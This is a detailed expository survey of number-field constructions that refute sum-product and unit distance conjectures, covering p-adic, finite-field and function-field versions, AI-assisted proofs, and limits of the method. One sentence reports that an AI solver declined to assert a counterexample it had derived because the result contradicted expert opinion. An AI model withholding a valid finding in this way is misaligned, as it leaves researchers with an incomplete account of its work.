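The unit equation is the special case in which x₁, …, x_k must all be units of a single field of degree d. Dividing by x, as above, does not help here because x need not be a unit. Evertse showed that the two-variable equation has at most 3 × 7^(3d) solutions. Niklasch, generalising a conjecture of Stewart, conjectured a much smaller bound of exp(d^(2/3 + o(1))).

Bloom and colleagues proved that the corresponding conjecture fails for some larger, fixed number of variables. For infinitely many degrees d, some field has at least C^d non-degenerate solutions, with a constant C > 1. Their proof compares two sums of units:

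x₁ + … + x_k = y₁ + … + y_k.

If all the terms come from G, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives at least |G|^(2k)/|kG| solutions. Choosing a large Y and then a much larger k makes this number at least |G|^(3k/2). Only about |G|^k of these are the obvious solutions, in which the y's are the x's in a different order. Another inequality shows that other kinds of degenerate solutions are too few to account for the rest. In each remaining solution, moving all but one term to the same side and dividing by the term left over, which is a unit, gives a solution of the unit equation in 2k − 1 variables.

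This argument cannot produce an equation in two variables. Each side of the comparison needs at least two units, so the shortest possible equation has three variables. Even with three variables, the estimates do not force any coincidences, for the same reason that G alone failed for two-term sums. Niklasch's conjecture for two variables is therefore still open.

### p-adic numbers and prime fields

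A number field can embed in systems other than the real and complex numbers. For each prime p, the **p-adic numbers** extend the rationals with a different notion of distance, in which two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. In the 7-adic numbers, for example, 1 and 344 are fairly close because they differ by 7³. The 7-adic numbers contain a square root of 2, so Q(√2) embeds in them. A number field embeds in the p-adic numbers whenever p splits completely in it, and the embedding preserves how many distinct sums and products a set has.

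To refute the sum-product conjecture for p-adic numbers, Bloom and colleagues therefore only needed suitable totally real fields in which p splits completely. They used a class field tower in which only the odd primes up to 23, other than p, can ramify. The tower's Galois group has at least five generators and at most one more relation than generators, so the Golod-Shafarevich criterion applies. For every p, the root discriminants are at most 111,546,435, the product of the eight odd primes up to 23, and the saving in the exponent does not depend on p. The results on longer sums and on linear equations extend to p-adic numbers in the same way.

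The **prime field** F_p consists of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1, with addition and multiplication modulo p. It has only p elements, so a set A with more than √p elements cannot have close to |A|² sums or products. In 2003, Bourgain, Katz and Tao made the first progress on the sum-product problem in finite fields, as Nautilus' *Smaller Is Better* recounts. They showed that, for sets within suitable size limits, either the number of sums or the number of products must be slightly larger than the set itself.

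Bloom and colleagues obtained counterexamples in F_p by reducing their sets modulo a prime ideal. In Q(√2) with p = 7, this means replacing √2 by 3, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2 on division by 7. The number a + b√2 then becomes the remainder of a + 3b. Reduction preserves addition and multiplication, so it cannot increase the number of distinct sums or products, but it may give different elements of A the same remainder. For example, 3 and √2 both become 3. Their difference, 3 − √2, has embeddings whose product is 3² − 2 = 7.

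If two elements have the same remainder, the product of all the embeddings of their difference is a multiple of p. For elements of A = GP, this product is at most (4Xe^Y)^d in absolute value, so if p is larger than that, the elements all have different remainders. Bloom and colleagues fix X and Y and let d grow like log p, which makes |A| a fixed power of p. For any δ between 0 and 1 and every sufficiently large prime p, they obtain a counterexample with between p^(fδ) and p^δ elements, where f is a fixed positive number below 1. An earlier method of Vu, Wood and Wood can transfer real counterexamples to prime fields, but it would have given only sets very small compared with p.

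The lower bounds for prime fields have also improved. When the sum-product paper appeared, the best exponent was 5/4, which Mohammadi and Stevens had proved for |A| < p^(1/2). *The Szemerédi–Trotter Estimate in Finite Field with its Applications* (2026) extends this exponent to |A| ≤ p^(2/3) by counting incidences, meaning pairs of a point and a line through it. The points are all pairs (s, m) with s in A + A and m in AA, and the lines are y = a(x − b) with a and b in A. Each line contains the point (b + c, ac) for every c in A, so there are at least |A|³ incidences. In this range, a set of M points and N lines has at most about (MN)^(2/3) incidences, apart from smaller terms. Comparing the two estimates gives |A + A| · |AA| ≥ |A|^(5/2), up to a constant factor, so |A + A| or |AA| is at least about |A|^(5/4).

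Lewko's *A Szemerédi–Trotter Theorem in Arbitrary Fields* (2026) proves a similar incidence bound with explicit constants and combines it with more elaborate sum-product arguments. The resulting exponents, each minus an arbitrarily small amount, are 52/41 (about 1.268) for |A| ≤ p^(41/71) and 49/38 (about 1.289) for |A| ≤ p^(1/3).

### Function fields

Bloom and colleagues found a much larger saving in the field F_q((t)). Its elements are power series in t, possibly with finitely many negative powers, whose coefficients lie in the finite field of q elements. The coefficient field itself has only q sums and q products, so the question is about sets whose size grows while q stays fixed.

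Polynomials in t give a simple version of the construction. Let G consist of products of linear factors t − a, with a in the coefficient field, and let P consist of polynomials with no root in that field. Apart from constant factors, each nonzero polynomial can be written in only one way as an element of G times an element of P, so the products in GP are distinct. But a coefficient field with q elements gives only q linear factors, so the number of elements of G of degree m grows like a power of m, while the number of polynomials of degree m grows like q^m. This makes G too sparse among the polynomials, just as the powers of 2 were too sparse among the whole numbers.

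An algebraic curve provides more factors, with rational functions on the curve replacing polynomials. The curve's **rational points**, which have coordinates in the coefficient field, replace the embeddings of a number field. Elements of G now have zeros only at rational points, while elements of P have no zeros at those points. The curve's **genus**, a measure of its complexity, replaces the discriminant. For a fixed q, getting more rational points eventually requires a larger genus, so the construction needs curves with as many rational points as possible for their genus.

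These curves replace the class field towers. For square q, Ihara and, independently, Tsfasman, Vlăduţ and Zink constructed sequences of curves whose ratio of rational points to genus tends to √q − 1. Drinfeld and Vlăduţ proved that no sequence has a larger limit. For q = 1024, the limit is 31.

With q = 1024 and genus g, the set A has about q^(38.06g) elements, so |A|² is about q^(76.1g). The sums and the products each number at most about q^(72.5g), or |A|^1.906. The table lists the exponents Bloom and colleagues calculated.

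| q | Characteristic | Exponent for sums | Exponent for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.939 | 1.941 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.964 | 1.972 |
| 1024 | 2 | 1.906 | 1.906 |
| 1681 | 41 | 1.910 | 1.912 |

The saving is much larger than the original 0.00000087 for real numbers because the constant factors are much smaller. The number field calculation loses a factor of √857.57, about 29, per embedding to the sparseness of the integers, and another factor of 225 in the size of G to the regulator bound. For the curves with q = 1024, the corresponding losses are each a factor of about q^(1/31), or 1.25, per rational point. The counts are also more precise, because the Riemann-Roch theorem gives the exact number of functions with a given bound on their poles once that bound is large enough, whereas the number field proof relies on how many separated points fit in a box.

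Because these losses are so small, the multipliers can be small too. An element of G has on average only about 1.3 zeros per rational point, whereas Y, which plays a similar role in the original real construction, is over a million. Even the exponent of 1.95835 that Zhang and colleagues reached for real numbers is above the value for q = 1024.

For an arbitrary prime p, Bloom and colleagues proved an upper bound of |A|^(2 − c/log p), using a theorem of Serre on curves with many points over any finite field. The saving shrinks as the characteristic p grows. Bloom and Jones proved the best lower bound that holds for all finite subsets of F_q((t)), which has exponent 6/5.

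### Expressions that mix sums and products

Within weeks, mathematicians used the same set A = GP to refute further conjectures. Balog had conjectured that AA + A, the set of all numbers ab + c with a, b and c in A, always has at least |A|² elements. An earlier construction had gone below this bound by a factor of a power of log log |A|, but many specialists still expected a lower bound of |A|^(2 − o(1)). In *More sum-product type counterexamples*, Roche-Newton, Schildkraut and Warren (2026) constructed arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which even AA + A + A has at most |A|^(2−c) elements, for some constant c > 0.

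Their proof takes two multipliers out of the whole expression:

g₁p₁g₂p₂ + g₃p₃ + g₄p₄ = g₁g₂(p₁p₂ + g₃g₁⁻¹g₂⁻¹p₃ + g₄g₁⁻¹g₂⁻¹p₄).

The inverse of a unit in G is also in G, so the multipliers inside the brackets are products of three elements of G, with embeddings of size at most e^(3Y). If X is at least e^(3Y), all three terms in the brackets have embeddings of size at most about X². The box of that size contains at most C^d · |P|² integers, which is within a factor of C^d of the bound |P|² that the original proof used for PP alone. The two extra terms therefore barely weaken the bound, and the improvement still comes from GG.

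Since (a + 1)(b + 1) = ab + a + b + 1, the same sets still have few products after 1 is added to every element. This refutes the common belief that max(|AA|, |(A + 1)(A + 1)|) is always at least |A|^(2 − o(1)). For integers, an argument of Shakan shows that AA + A does have an exponent of 2. As far as Roche-Newton and colleagues know, AA + A is the first polynomial expression proved to have different exponents for real numbers and integers.

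Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, kept the additive boxes but replaced the units with split primes. The question here is how few values a polynomial f(x, y) can take when x and y range over sets of n real numbers. The polynomials x + y and xy can each take as few as 2n − 1 values. Elekes and Rónyai proved in 2000 that only polynomials closely related to these two can have so few values. Elekes conjectured that all others take at least n^(2 − o(1)) values. Pohoata disproved this with

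f(x, y) = x + y + (x − y)².

The proof first studies Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of distinct odd primes that split completely in every field of a tower. Modulo any prime ideal above one of these primes, the first term vanishes and the value is a square. Only (p + 1)/2 of the p remainders modulo p are squares. For example, the squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4. A field of degree d has d prime ideals above each of these primes, and each ideal restricts the value separately, so the polynomial can take at most a fraction ρ^d of the remainders modulo Q, for a fixed ρ < 1. With enough primes in Q, this outweighs the constant factors lost in counting lattice points and gives a power saving. Dividing every element of the box by Q then turns the polynomial into f, apart from a constant factor.

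Solymosi combined the two original counterexamples in one set of complex numbers. For some c > 0 and every ε between 0 and 1, there are arbitrarily large sets A with

|A + A| ≤ |A|^(1+ε), |AA| ≤ |A|^(2−cε), and at least |A|^(1+cε) unit distances.

The set is U(T + B), where U consists of directions from the unit distance proof, B is a window of lattice points and T is a whole number. Multiplying by a direction rotates T + B without changing its distances, and a suitable T keeps the rotated copies disjoint. The directions also take over the role of the units. The exponents of their prime ideals range over a box, and multiplying two directions adds these exponents, so UU is much smaller than |U|². The sums stay few because

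u(T + x) + v(T + y) = T(u + v) + (ux + vy),

and the number of possible values of each term on the right does not depend on T.

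## How much number theory does the idea need?

Both original counterexamples depend on class field towers, which few combinatorialists had used. In his July post on What's new comparing Erdős's grid with the OpenAI proof, Terence Tao tried to obtain the unit distance constructions with as little algebraic number theory as possible. He places the constructions on one scale and adds an intermediate one, found with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. It needs only square roots of ordinary primes and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances, which is more than the grid gives but not a power saving.

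### Two parameters

Tao looks for integers w of a number field with w·w̄ = m, where m is the product of t primes of size about T, and rescales at the end so that the distance √m becomes 1. As in the earlier comparison, a field of degree D where these primes split completely gives about 2^(Dt/2) such numbers. The window has a radius of about √m, so it contains about

n ≈ (√m)^D ≈ T^(Dt/2)

points, and the number of unit distances is about n^(1 + log 2/log T).

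The t smallest suitable primes go up to about t log t, so log T is close to log t and the estimate becomes n^(1 + log 2/log t). Using fewer primes therefore gives a better exponent. But log n is roughly proportional to D·t·log t, so a large set built from few primes needs a field of large degree.

| Construction | Number of primes t | Degree D | Excess of the exponent over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | about log n/log log n | 2 | log 2/log log n |
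| Mythos | grows, with log t about log log log n | exponential in t/log t | c/log log log n |
| OpenAI | fixed | proportional to log n | constant |

Any other fixed D gives Erdős's bound again, which agrees with Sawin's argument about fixed fields. Letting D grow like a power of t improves the bound slightly. If D = t^k, then log log n is about (k + 1) log t, and the excess is about (k + 1) · log 2/log log n. We can make the constant as large as we like by increasing k, which would be enough to refute the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture, the upper bound n^(1 + C/log log n). For the excess to shrink more slowly than 1/log log n, D must grow faster than every fixed power of t.

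### A field of square roots

This estimate assumes that many small primes split completely in a field of very high degree. In a field with D symmetries, only about one prime in D splits completely. So the primes would typically have to be larger than D, which would make log T comparable to log log n and reduce the gain to Erdős's. Even proving that enough such primes exist near the expected size raises hard questions, such as whether Siegel zeros exist. The OpenAI proof avoids this problem by building the tower around primes chosen in advance.

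The Mythos construction accepts primes that split only halfway, as Sawin's does. Its field is

Q(i, √q₁, √q₂, …, √q_g),

where q₁, …, q_g are distinct primes. Each square root doubles the degree, so D = 2^(g+1). A whole number may have no square root modulo a prime p, but the field with p² elements contains square roots of all the remainders modulo p. However many square roots we adjoin, an odd prime p that is not one of the q's therefore factors into prime ideals of norm at most p². If p also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then −1 is a square modulo p, and the prime ideals form conjugate pairs. Every such prime gives at least D/4 pairs, so there is no need to search for special primes.

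The field Q(i, √3), of degree 4, shows both cases. Modulo 13, −1 is the square of 5 and 3 is the square of 4. Replacing i by 5 or −5 and √3 by 4 or −4 gives four ways to reduce an integer of the field modulo 13. Conjugation changes the sign of i, so these form two conjugate pairs. Modulo 5, −1 is the square of 2, but 3 is not a square, so √3 must go to an element of the field with 25 elements. This leaves only one conjugate pair, with i going to 2 in one member and to −2 in the other.

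Tao avoids ideals and class numbers by weakening the equation w·w̄ = m to a congruence, requiring only that w·w̄ be a multiple of m. He works in the ring B of whole-number combinations of products of i and the square roots, which may be slightly smaller than the full ring of integers. For each prime p dividing m, he chooses one reduction from every conjugate pair, and he defines Λ as the set of elements of B that all the chosen reductions send to 0. If w is in Λ, the other reduction in each pair sends w̄ to 0. Every reduction then sends w·w̄ to 0, so w·w̄ is a multiple of p.

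In the example with p = 5, the reduction with i = 2 gives the numbers x + yi + z√3 + ui√3 for which x + 2y and z + 2u are both multiples of 5. One of them is 1 + 2i, whose product with its conjugate is exactly 5. Another is (1 + √3)(1 + 2i), but its product with its conjugate is 5(4 + 2√3), so it satisfies the congruence but not the original equation.

Combining the choices for all t primes gives at least 2^(Dt/4) different lattices Λ. Each contains one in every m^(D/2) elements of B, so its repeating cell is m^(D/2) times as large as B's. Tao finds a short vector in each using **Minkowski's theorem**, which implies that a D-dimensional lattice whose cell has volume V contains a nonzero point with all coordinates at most about V^(1/D).

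Let E be a fixed power of the product q₁q₂…q_g, large enough that the cell of B has volume at most E^D. The rest is a counting argument.

- Each Λ contains a nonzero w whose embeddings have absolute value at most about E√m.
- For this w, w·w̄ = am, where a is an element of B with embeddings at most about E². There are at most E^(CD) such elements, for some constant C.
- Different lattices may produce the same w, but not often. If w lies in two of them, then a is divisible by extra prime ideals above the primes in m, and a is too small to have many of these.

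By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(Dt/4)/E^(CD) different numbers w have the same a, where C is now a larger constant. In any given embedding, these w all have the same absolute value, so rescaling turns them into directions for the unit distance problem.

The choices outweigh the losses if t is much larger than log E, which is about g log g, so Tao can take g to be a small multiple of t/log t. This makes D = 2^(g+1) larger than any fixed power of t. The number of points is still roughly T^(Dt/2). Halfway splitting halves the gain in the exponent, so the number of unit distances is about n^(1 + log 2/(2 log t)). Since log log n is proportional to g, log log log n is about log t, and the bound becomes n^(1 + c/log log log n). At n = 10^(10^21), log log log n is only about 3.9.

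### Putting the towers back

The excess still tends to 0 because each additional square root multiplies E by a power of a new prime. The number g of square roots is about log₂ D, so t must grow slightly faster than log D to outweigh the loss, and the primes grow with it. In a class field tower with bounded root discriminants, E can be a constant. A large enough fixed t then outweighs the losses at every degree, and the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. According to What's new, the Mythos construction recovers the full OpenAI theorem in this way.

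With the tower, the chosen primes do not automatically split at least halfway, as they do with square roots. The proof therefore has to impose this with extra relations, as Sawin's does.

Tao can easily imagine the discoveries happening in the other order, with a human or an AI first finding the square-root version as a natural modification of Erdős's grid and the towers being introduced later as an improvement.

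### What Mythos produced

The same square-root field appears in a one-page proof by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Alpöge refutes only the stronger form of the conjecture, for which a g proportional to log t is enough, and this makes D a fixed power of t. The proof uses ideals and a bound on the class number where Tao uses the congruence.

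*The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes this proof in the proof checker Lean. Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex produced the formalization in one working day, on 11 June. The only analytic result it relies on is a form of the prime number theorem. A separate program, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, checks that the formal proof proves exactly the stated theorem.

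Anthropic published a different argument. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, received the problem and developed approaches using Mythos. One copy then summarised these approaches for further copies, which also worked independently. OpenAI had already announced that the conjecture was false, but the article does not specify whether the prompt included that fact. Another model, Opus 4.7, prepared the published write-up.

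That write-up appears to be *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a 13-page document on Anthropic's website by 26 May. It lists no author or model. Its construction uses a class field tower but no split primes. The points are pairs (x, y) of integers of a field K, up to a factor of ½, and one real embedding of K maps both coordinates to real numbers.

Among pairs of ordinary whole numbers, only four have length 1. Some larger fields have infinitely many. Writing s for the fourth root of 2, the field Q(s) contains the pair

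(3 − 2√2, s(2√2 − 2)), or about (0.172, 0.985),

and the squares of its coordinates add up to exactly 1. Repeating the rotation that takes (1, 0) to this pair produces infinitely many more. But in the embeddings that send √2 to −√2, the first coordinate becomes 3 + 2√2, about 5.83, and further rotations make the coordinates grow exponentially. The window therefore has to be large. Alon and colleagues name the absence of this problem as a key reason for using CM fields, where an element with absolute value 1 in one embedding has absolute value 1 in all of them.

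The fields in Anthropic's document have degree d and d/4 independent rotations of this kind. If the window has radius M, the number of directions is at least about (log M)^(d/4), while all the losses together are at most C^d for some constant C. The document takes M = d² and obtains

n^(1 + c · log log log n/log log n)

unit distances for infinitely many n. This refutes the stronger form of the conjecture but not the weaker one, and it is a smaller bound than that of the square-root construction. Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. The Decoder adds that Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

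The document's inequalities hold for every M above a fixed size, so a better choice is to keep M constant as d grows. If that constant is large enough, (log M)^(d/4) exceeds C^d by a factor exponential in d, while log n is only proportional to d. This gives a power saving, although the document's constants make the excess only about 10^-72. With M = d², log n grows like d log d, and by Solymosi's rank threshold, d/4 independent directions are too few for a power saving. Bloom and colleagues kept the corresponding parameter Y fixed in their box of units.

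In a July document, *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, Anthropic describes an AI solver that used similar units to construct a sum-product counterexample without access to earlier work. The solver declined to assert the result because it contradicted expert opinion.

### Horizontal and vertical amplification

Tao describes two ways of enlarging a construction, using names he takes from Pohoata. **Horizontal amplification** adds more primes, as Erdős did, and **vertical amplification** raises the degree of the field, as the OpenAI proof does. Pohoata's counterexample to Elekes's conjecture uses both, and the Mythos construction does both at once.

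Pohoata's polynomial Q(x + y) + (x − y)² shows the difference. Its values are squares modulo each prime factor of Q. With Q = 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, this leaves 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 of the 105 possible remainders, or about 23%. For x and y between 1 and N, Pohoata takes Q up to N, which allows about log N/log log N prime factors. Each prime roughly halves the number of possible remainders, so the polynomial takes at most about N^(2 − c/log log N) values, for any c below log 2. This reduction has the same form as Erdős's gain in the grid, and is also smaller than any fixed power of N.

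In a field of degree d where 3, 5 and 7 split completely, the fraction becomes (24/105)^d, which can give a power saving. But the estimates for counting lattice points lose a factor of up to (13r)^d, where r bounds the root discriminant, so the fraction per dimension must be below 1/(13r). If r were 1,000, this would require at least 14 primes. Pohoata uses enough primes to get below this threshold, then lets the degree grow.

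The resulting sets A can also have at most |A|^(1+ε) sums, for any fixed ε > 0, though the saving for the polynomial then depends on ε. However, Solymosi and Zahl had already proved a lower bound of about n^(3/2) on the number of values that any polynomial covered by Elekes's conjecture takes on two sets of n real numbers.

Horizontal amplification can also give upper bounds. A **Sidon set** is a set of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, apart from the order of the terms. Croot, Mao, Pohoata, Sheffer and Yip proved that a Sidon set chosen from the first N squares has at most N^(1 − c/log log N) elements. They proved a bound of the same form for subsets of an N-by-N grid in which no distance occurs twice.

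Pohoata announced a vertical version of the grid argument with Lee and Zhu. For some c > 0 there is a set of n points with all of these properties:

- Some distance occurs at least n^(1+c) times.
- Every subset of at least n^(1/2−c) points contains a repeated distance.
- Every subset of at least n^(1−c) points contains an isosceles triangle, which confirms a conjecture of Erdős from 1980.

All three follow from the lower bound on repeated distances that Lee, Pohoata and Zhu proved for every subset A of their Minkowski grid. For the triangles, if a distance occurs more than |A| times within A, then some point of A has at least three others at that distance, and two of these form an isosceles triangle with it.

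The number theory that vertical amplification needs depends on the problem. Pohoata's proof requires bounded root discriminants and split primes, but the sum-product proof doesn't need split primes. In harmonic analysis, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) uses totally real fields with bounded root discriminants, whose degrees are the powers of 2.

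High-degree fields can also be useful without any amplification of this kind. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) fixes the field and then lets the box grow. It considers only elements whose embeddings add up to 0, which removes one of the d dimensions. In a field of higher degree, one dimension is a smaller share of the total. The argument needs no tower, split primes or regulator bound, and the field generated by 2cos(2π/p) suffices for a large enough prime p.

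## Where does the idea fail to carry over?

In the unit distance proof, a conjugate pair of prime ideals multiplies the number of directions by k + 1, however large the prime. The losses from the discriminant and the class number are at most exponential in the degree, so a single split prime outweighs them once k is large enough. In his comments in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin estimated what the same fields would give for two closely related geometry problems. In both, a prime contributes a factor barely above 1, while the losses are as large as before.

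### Distinct distances

The distinct distances problem is to find how few different distances n points in the plane can determine. The four corners of a square determine two, the side and the diagonal. Erdős's square grid determines n/√(log n) distances, up to a constant factor.

A set with few distinct distances must have one that occurs often. If n points determine only m distances, then one of those distances occurs among at least n(n − 1)/(2m) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and rescaling the set makes that distance 1. The converse fails because one distance can occur very often while all the others differ, so the new point sets need not have few distances.

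Gowers writes that this connection misled him. The unit distance conjecture would have implied that n points always determine almost n distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that consequence, so he expected a proof of the conjecture to follow eventually.

Guth and Katz proved that n points determine at least n/log n distinct distances, up to a constant factor. The grid exceeds this bound by a factor of √(log n), which is only about 15 for 10^100 points. So no construction can improve on the grid by a fixed power of n, as constructions from number fields did in the other two problems.

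By Sawin's estimate, the number fields do worse than the Gaussian integers because they allow more possible distances per point. Let F be a totally real field of degree d with discriminant Δ_F, and let K be a CM field above it with discriminant Δ_K. The point set consists of the integers of K whose embeddings all have absolute value at most R. Apart from a constant factor per dimension, there are R^(2d)/√Δ_K of them. The squared distance between two points with difference w is w·w̄, an integer of F whose embeddings all lie between 0 and 4R². There are about R^(2d)/√Δ_F such integers. Since Δ_K is at least Δ_F², the possible squared distances outnumber the points by a factor of at least √Δ_F. This factor is 1 for the Gaussian integers, but it grows exponentially with d in a class field tower.

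Primes help by preventing some of these integers from occurring as squared distances. For example, 3 stays prime in the Gaussian integers, so a sum of two squares cannot be divisible by 3 an odd number of times. This excludes a quarter of all whole numbers, including 3, 6 and 12. In general, a prime ideal of F with norm N that stays prime in K reduces the number of possible squared distances by a factor of 1 + 1/N, which is 4/3 for the ordinary prime 3. In Erdős's grid, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 together produce the factor √(log n).

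A prime ideal of norm 101 saves only 1% this way, and there is no multiplicity k to raise. The largest saving would require many small primes to split completely in F, with all their prime ideals staying prime in K. If all primes up to k did this, and their effects were independent, the saving per dimension would be the product of 1 + 1/p over those primes, which is about 1.08 log k by a theorem of Mertens.

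Saving a factor of 10 per dimension would thus require all of the roughly 1,250 primes below 10,300 to split. Each of these primes adds a relation to the tower, and by the Golod-Shafarevich criterion 1,250 extra relations require at least 73 generators, and so at least 74 ramified primes. The 74 smallest odd primes are among those that should split, but even if they could ramify instead, the square roots behind the generators would already make √Δ_F about 10^38 per dimension.

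A larger k makes the comparison worse. In Sawin's general estimate, the logarithm of the saving per dimension is about log log k, while the logarithm of the loss is at least of order √(k/log k).

Primes that split only halfway, which helped Sawin so much with unit distances, are almost useless here. Each has half as many prime ideals above it, all of norm p², as a prime that splits completely, so it saves a factor of √(1 + 1/p²) per dimension. The product of these factors over all primes is only about 1.23.

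Guth and Katz's theorem also means that no other tower would make the method work. If some fixed choice of R and primes gave even a small net gain in each dimension, that gain would become a power saving as the degree grew, which their theorem rules out. *The Erdős distinct distances problem in ℝ³* (August 2026) proves a similar limit in three dimensions, where N points determine at least N^(2/3 − o(1)) distances. The cubic grid already achieves the exponent 2/3.

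### Unit distances in three dimensions

The unit distance problem starts from a higher exponent in space than in the plane. A ball containing n points of the cubic grid has radius about n^(1/3), so the squared distances between its points are whole numbers up to a constant times n^(2/3). The points form about n² pairs, so some distance occurs at least about n²/n^(2/3) = n^(4/3) times. Choosing the distance carefully improves this to n^(4/3) · log log n.

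In three dimensions, the number of grid points at distance √m from the origin is the number of ways to write m as x² + y² + z². There are 96 ways for m = 41 but only 24 for m = 43. In the plane, the prime factors of m determine the count, and each suitable new prime doubles it. Sums of three squares do not follow this rule. For example, 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are both sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not.

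The count is the product of √m, a bounded factor and a number written L(1, χ), which is itself a product over all primes. A prime p contributes p/(p − 1) if it splits in the field obtained by adjoining √−m to the rationals, and p/(p + 1) if it stays prime there. The primes 3, 5 and 7 all split for m = 41 and all stay prime for m = 43, so their factors multiply to 2.19 for m = 41 and 0.55 for m = 43. This fourfold difference matches the one between the counts, 96 and 24, though partly by luck, since the other primes also affect the counts.

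Choosing m so that many small primes split makes the product large. Walfisz showed that the product exceeds log log m for infinitely many m. Littlewood had shown that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, it is at most a constant multiple of log log m. At n = 10^100, log log n is about 5.4.

To use a totally real field F of degree d, Sawin replaces x² + y² + z² by a quadratic form Q in three variables with coefficients in F, positive in every embedding. The points are triples of integers of F whose length is at most R in every embedding. Each of the three coordinates loses a factor of √Δ_F to the sparseness of the integers, so n contains the factor Δ_F^(−3/2) and n^(4/3) contains Δ_F^(−2). The number of pairs at a typical distance is n² divided by the number of possible squared distances, which is about R^(2d)/√Δ_F, so it contains Δ_F^(−5/2). A typical distance therefore occurs too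 rarely by a factor of √Δ_F. The discriminant of the form, Δ_Q, causes a further loss. Apart from constant factors per dimension, beating n^(4/3) requires

L(1, χ) > N(Δ_Q)^(1/3) · √Δ_F,

where N(Δ_Q) is the norm of Δ_Q and L(1, χ) is now a product over the prime ideals of F.

The left side again grows too slowly. If 101 splits as far as possible, it contributes a factor of 101/100 per dimension. If all primes up to k split this way, the product is about 1.78 log k, which is of the same order as the saving for distinct distances, and forcing them to split enlarges Δ_F just as much. There is also a new difficulty, because every prime ideal that stays prime when the square root associated with χ is adjoined reduces the product, whereas an unfavorable prime in the distinct distances problem merely fails to help. Sawin calls these serious obstacles but does not claim to have proved them insurmountable.

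In the same paper, Victor Wang describes problems that lack even more of the multiplicative structure, with kth powers in place of squares and points in k dimensions. For points in an integer box, the unit distance problem then becomes a question of how many ways a whole number can be a sum of k kth powers. For two squares, the number of ways is smaller than any fixed power of the number. Mahler showed that this fails for three cubes, and the question is open for fourth powers and higher. The distinct distances problem becomes a question of how many whole numbers are such sums, which is already difficult for three cubes.

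### The sum-product conjecture for whole numbers

The counterexamples to the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers lie in fields whose degree grows like log |A|. They cannot be carried over directly to the rationals. For example, no map that preserves addition and multiplication sends Q(√2) into the rationals, because it would have to send √2 to a rational number whose square is 2, and no such number exists.

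The most direct imitation also fails for whole numbers because a whole number up to T has at most T^(o(1)) divisors. If every element of A is at most |A|^C for some fixed C, then each product arises in at most |A|^(o(1)) ways, so AA has at least |A|^(2 − o(1)) elements. A counterexample would have to contain numbers larger than any fixed power of |A|.

In the sets that Bloom and colleagues constructed, the norms of the elements are no larger than a fixed power of |A|, but the divisor argument still fails because of units. Unique factorisation into ideals limits how many ideals can divide a product, but an ideal made up of the multiples of one number has as many generators as the field has units. In a field whose unit group has rank r, the relevant number of units is at most about (log T)^r, where T bounds the embeddings of the elements. For fixed r this is smaller than any power of T, but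 when r grows like log |A| it can be a power of |A|. The whole numbers have only two units, 1 and −1, so this way around the divisor argument isn't available there.

In October, Zhang and colleagues proved the conjecture for another large class of sets. They consider sets of N nonzero numbers, each divisible by at most k different primes. The numbers can be arbitrarily large, and different numbers can have different prime factors. If k is much smaller than log N/log log N, the number of sums or the number of products is at least N^(2 − o(1)). For whole numbers, Hanson, Rudnev, Shkredov and Zhelezov had reached the exponent 5/3 under this kind of condition, and Agrawal, Bloom and Petridis had raised it to 12/7. The new theorem holds in every fixed number field, where k counts prime ideals instead of primes, including those in denominators.

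A counterexample in the whole numbers would thus need very large elements, most of them with many different prime factors. Zhang and colleagues still described the general integer case as a conjecture in late October 2026. Misha Rudnev of the University of Bristol, one of the mathematicians behind the exponent 5/3, thinks Erdős's intuition may still be right for whole numbers, according to Exame's *IA matemática ajuda a resolver problema que desafiava cientistas há 50 anos* (2026).

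### One field, and many fields of the same degree

Lemley and Chew's theorem covers more than the boxes of integers and units in the original construction. Under two conditions, it applies to a sequence of growing sets A = PG inside a single number field F, which need not be totally real.

- Multiplying P by a suitable number turns its nonzero elements into integers of F whose embeddings are at most a fixed power of |P|.
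- G lies in a fixed multiplicative group with finitely many generators, not all of them roots of unity. The exponents of its elements lie in a box of side about Y, and G fills at least a fixed proportion of that box.

In the rationals, for example, the theorem covers the set of all products p·2^a·3^b with p at most X and a and b at most Y. It also allows multipliers built from a fixed collection of split primes, so returning to the first version of the sum-product construction would not help in a fixed field.

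All these sets satisfy the conjecture, because a power saving in the products would make almost every pair's sum different. Suppose two pairs have the same sum, x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄, where x₁ is far larger than x₂ and x₃ is far larger than x₄. Then x₁/x₃ is extremely close to 1. This ratio is a quotient of two elements of P times powers of the fixed generators. Theorems of Matveev, for ordinary absolute values, and Yu, for p-adic ones, limit how close such a number can be to 1 without equalling it, so x₁ = x₃ and therefore x₂ = x₄.

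The argument requires the logarithms of the two terms to differ by at least a constant times (log Y)^(ρ+4), where ρ is the rank of the group G and Y is the scale on which the logarithms of its elements vary. In a fixed group, this difference is tiny compared with Y, so nearly all pairs qualify. When the rank grows with the set, as it does in the counterexamples, the argument proves nothing.

Ilya Shkredov of Purdue University posed the problem to Lemley and Chew. They used several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and report that some of the key arguments came from the models.

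Zhang and colleagues remove the requirement that G fill a fixed proportion of a box. They also allow the group to change from one set to the next, although the field stays fixed. The number of independent directions in the group's prime factorisations must stay much smaller than log N/log log N, where N = |A|. Their lower bound also allows for a P with few products of its own, but it weakens by exactly the factor that P saves.

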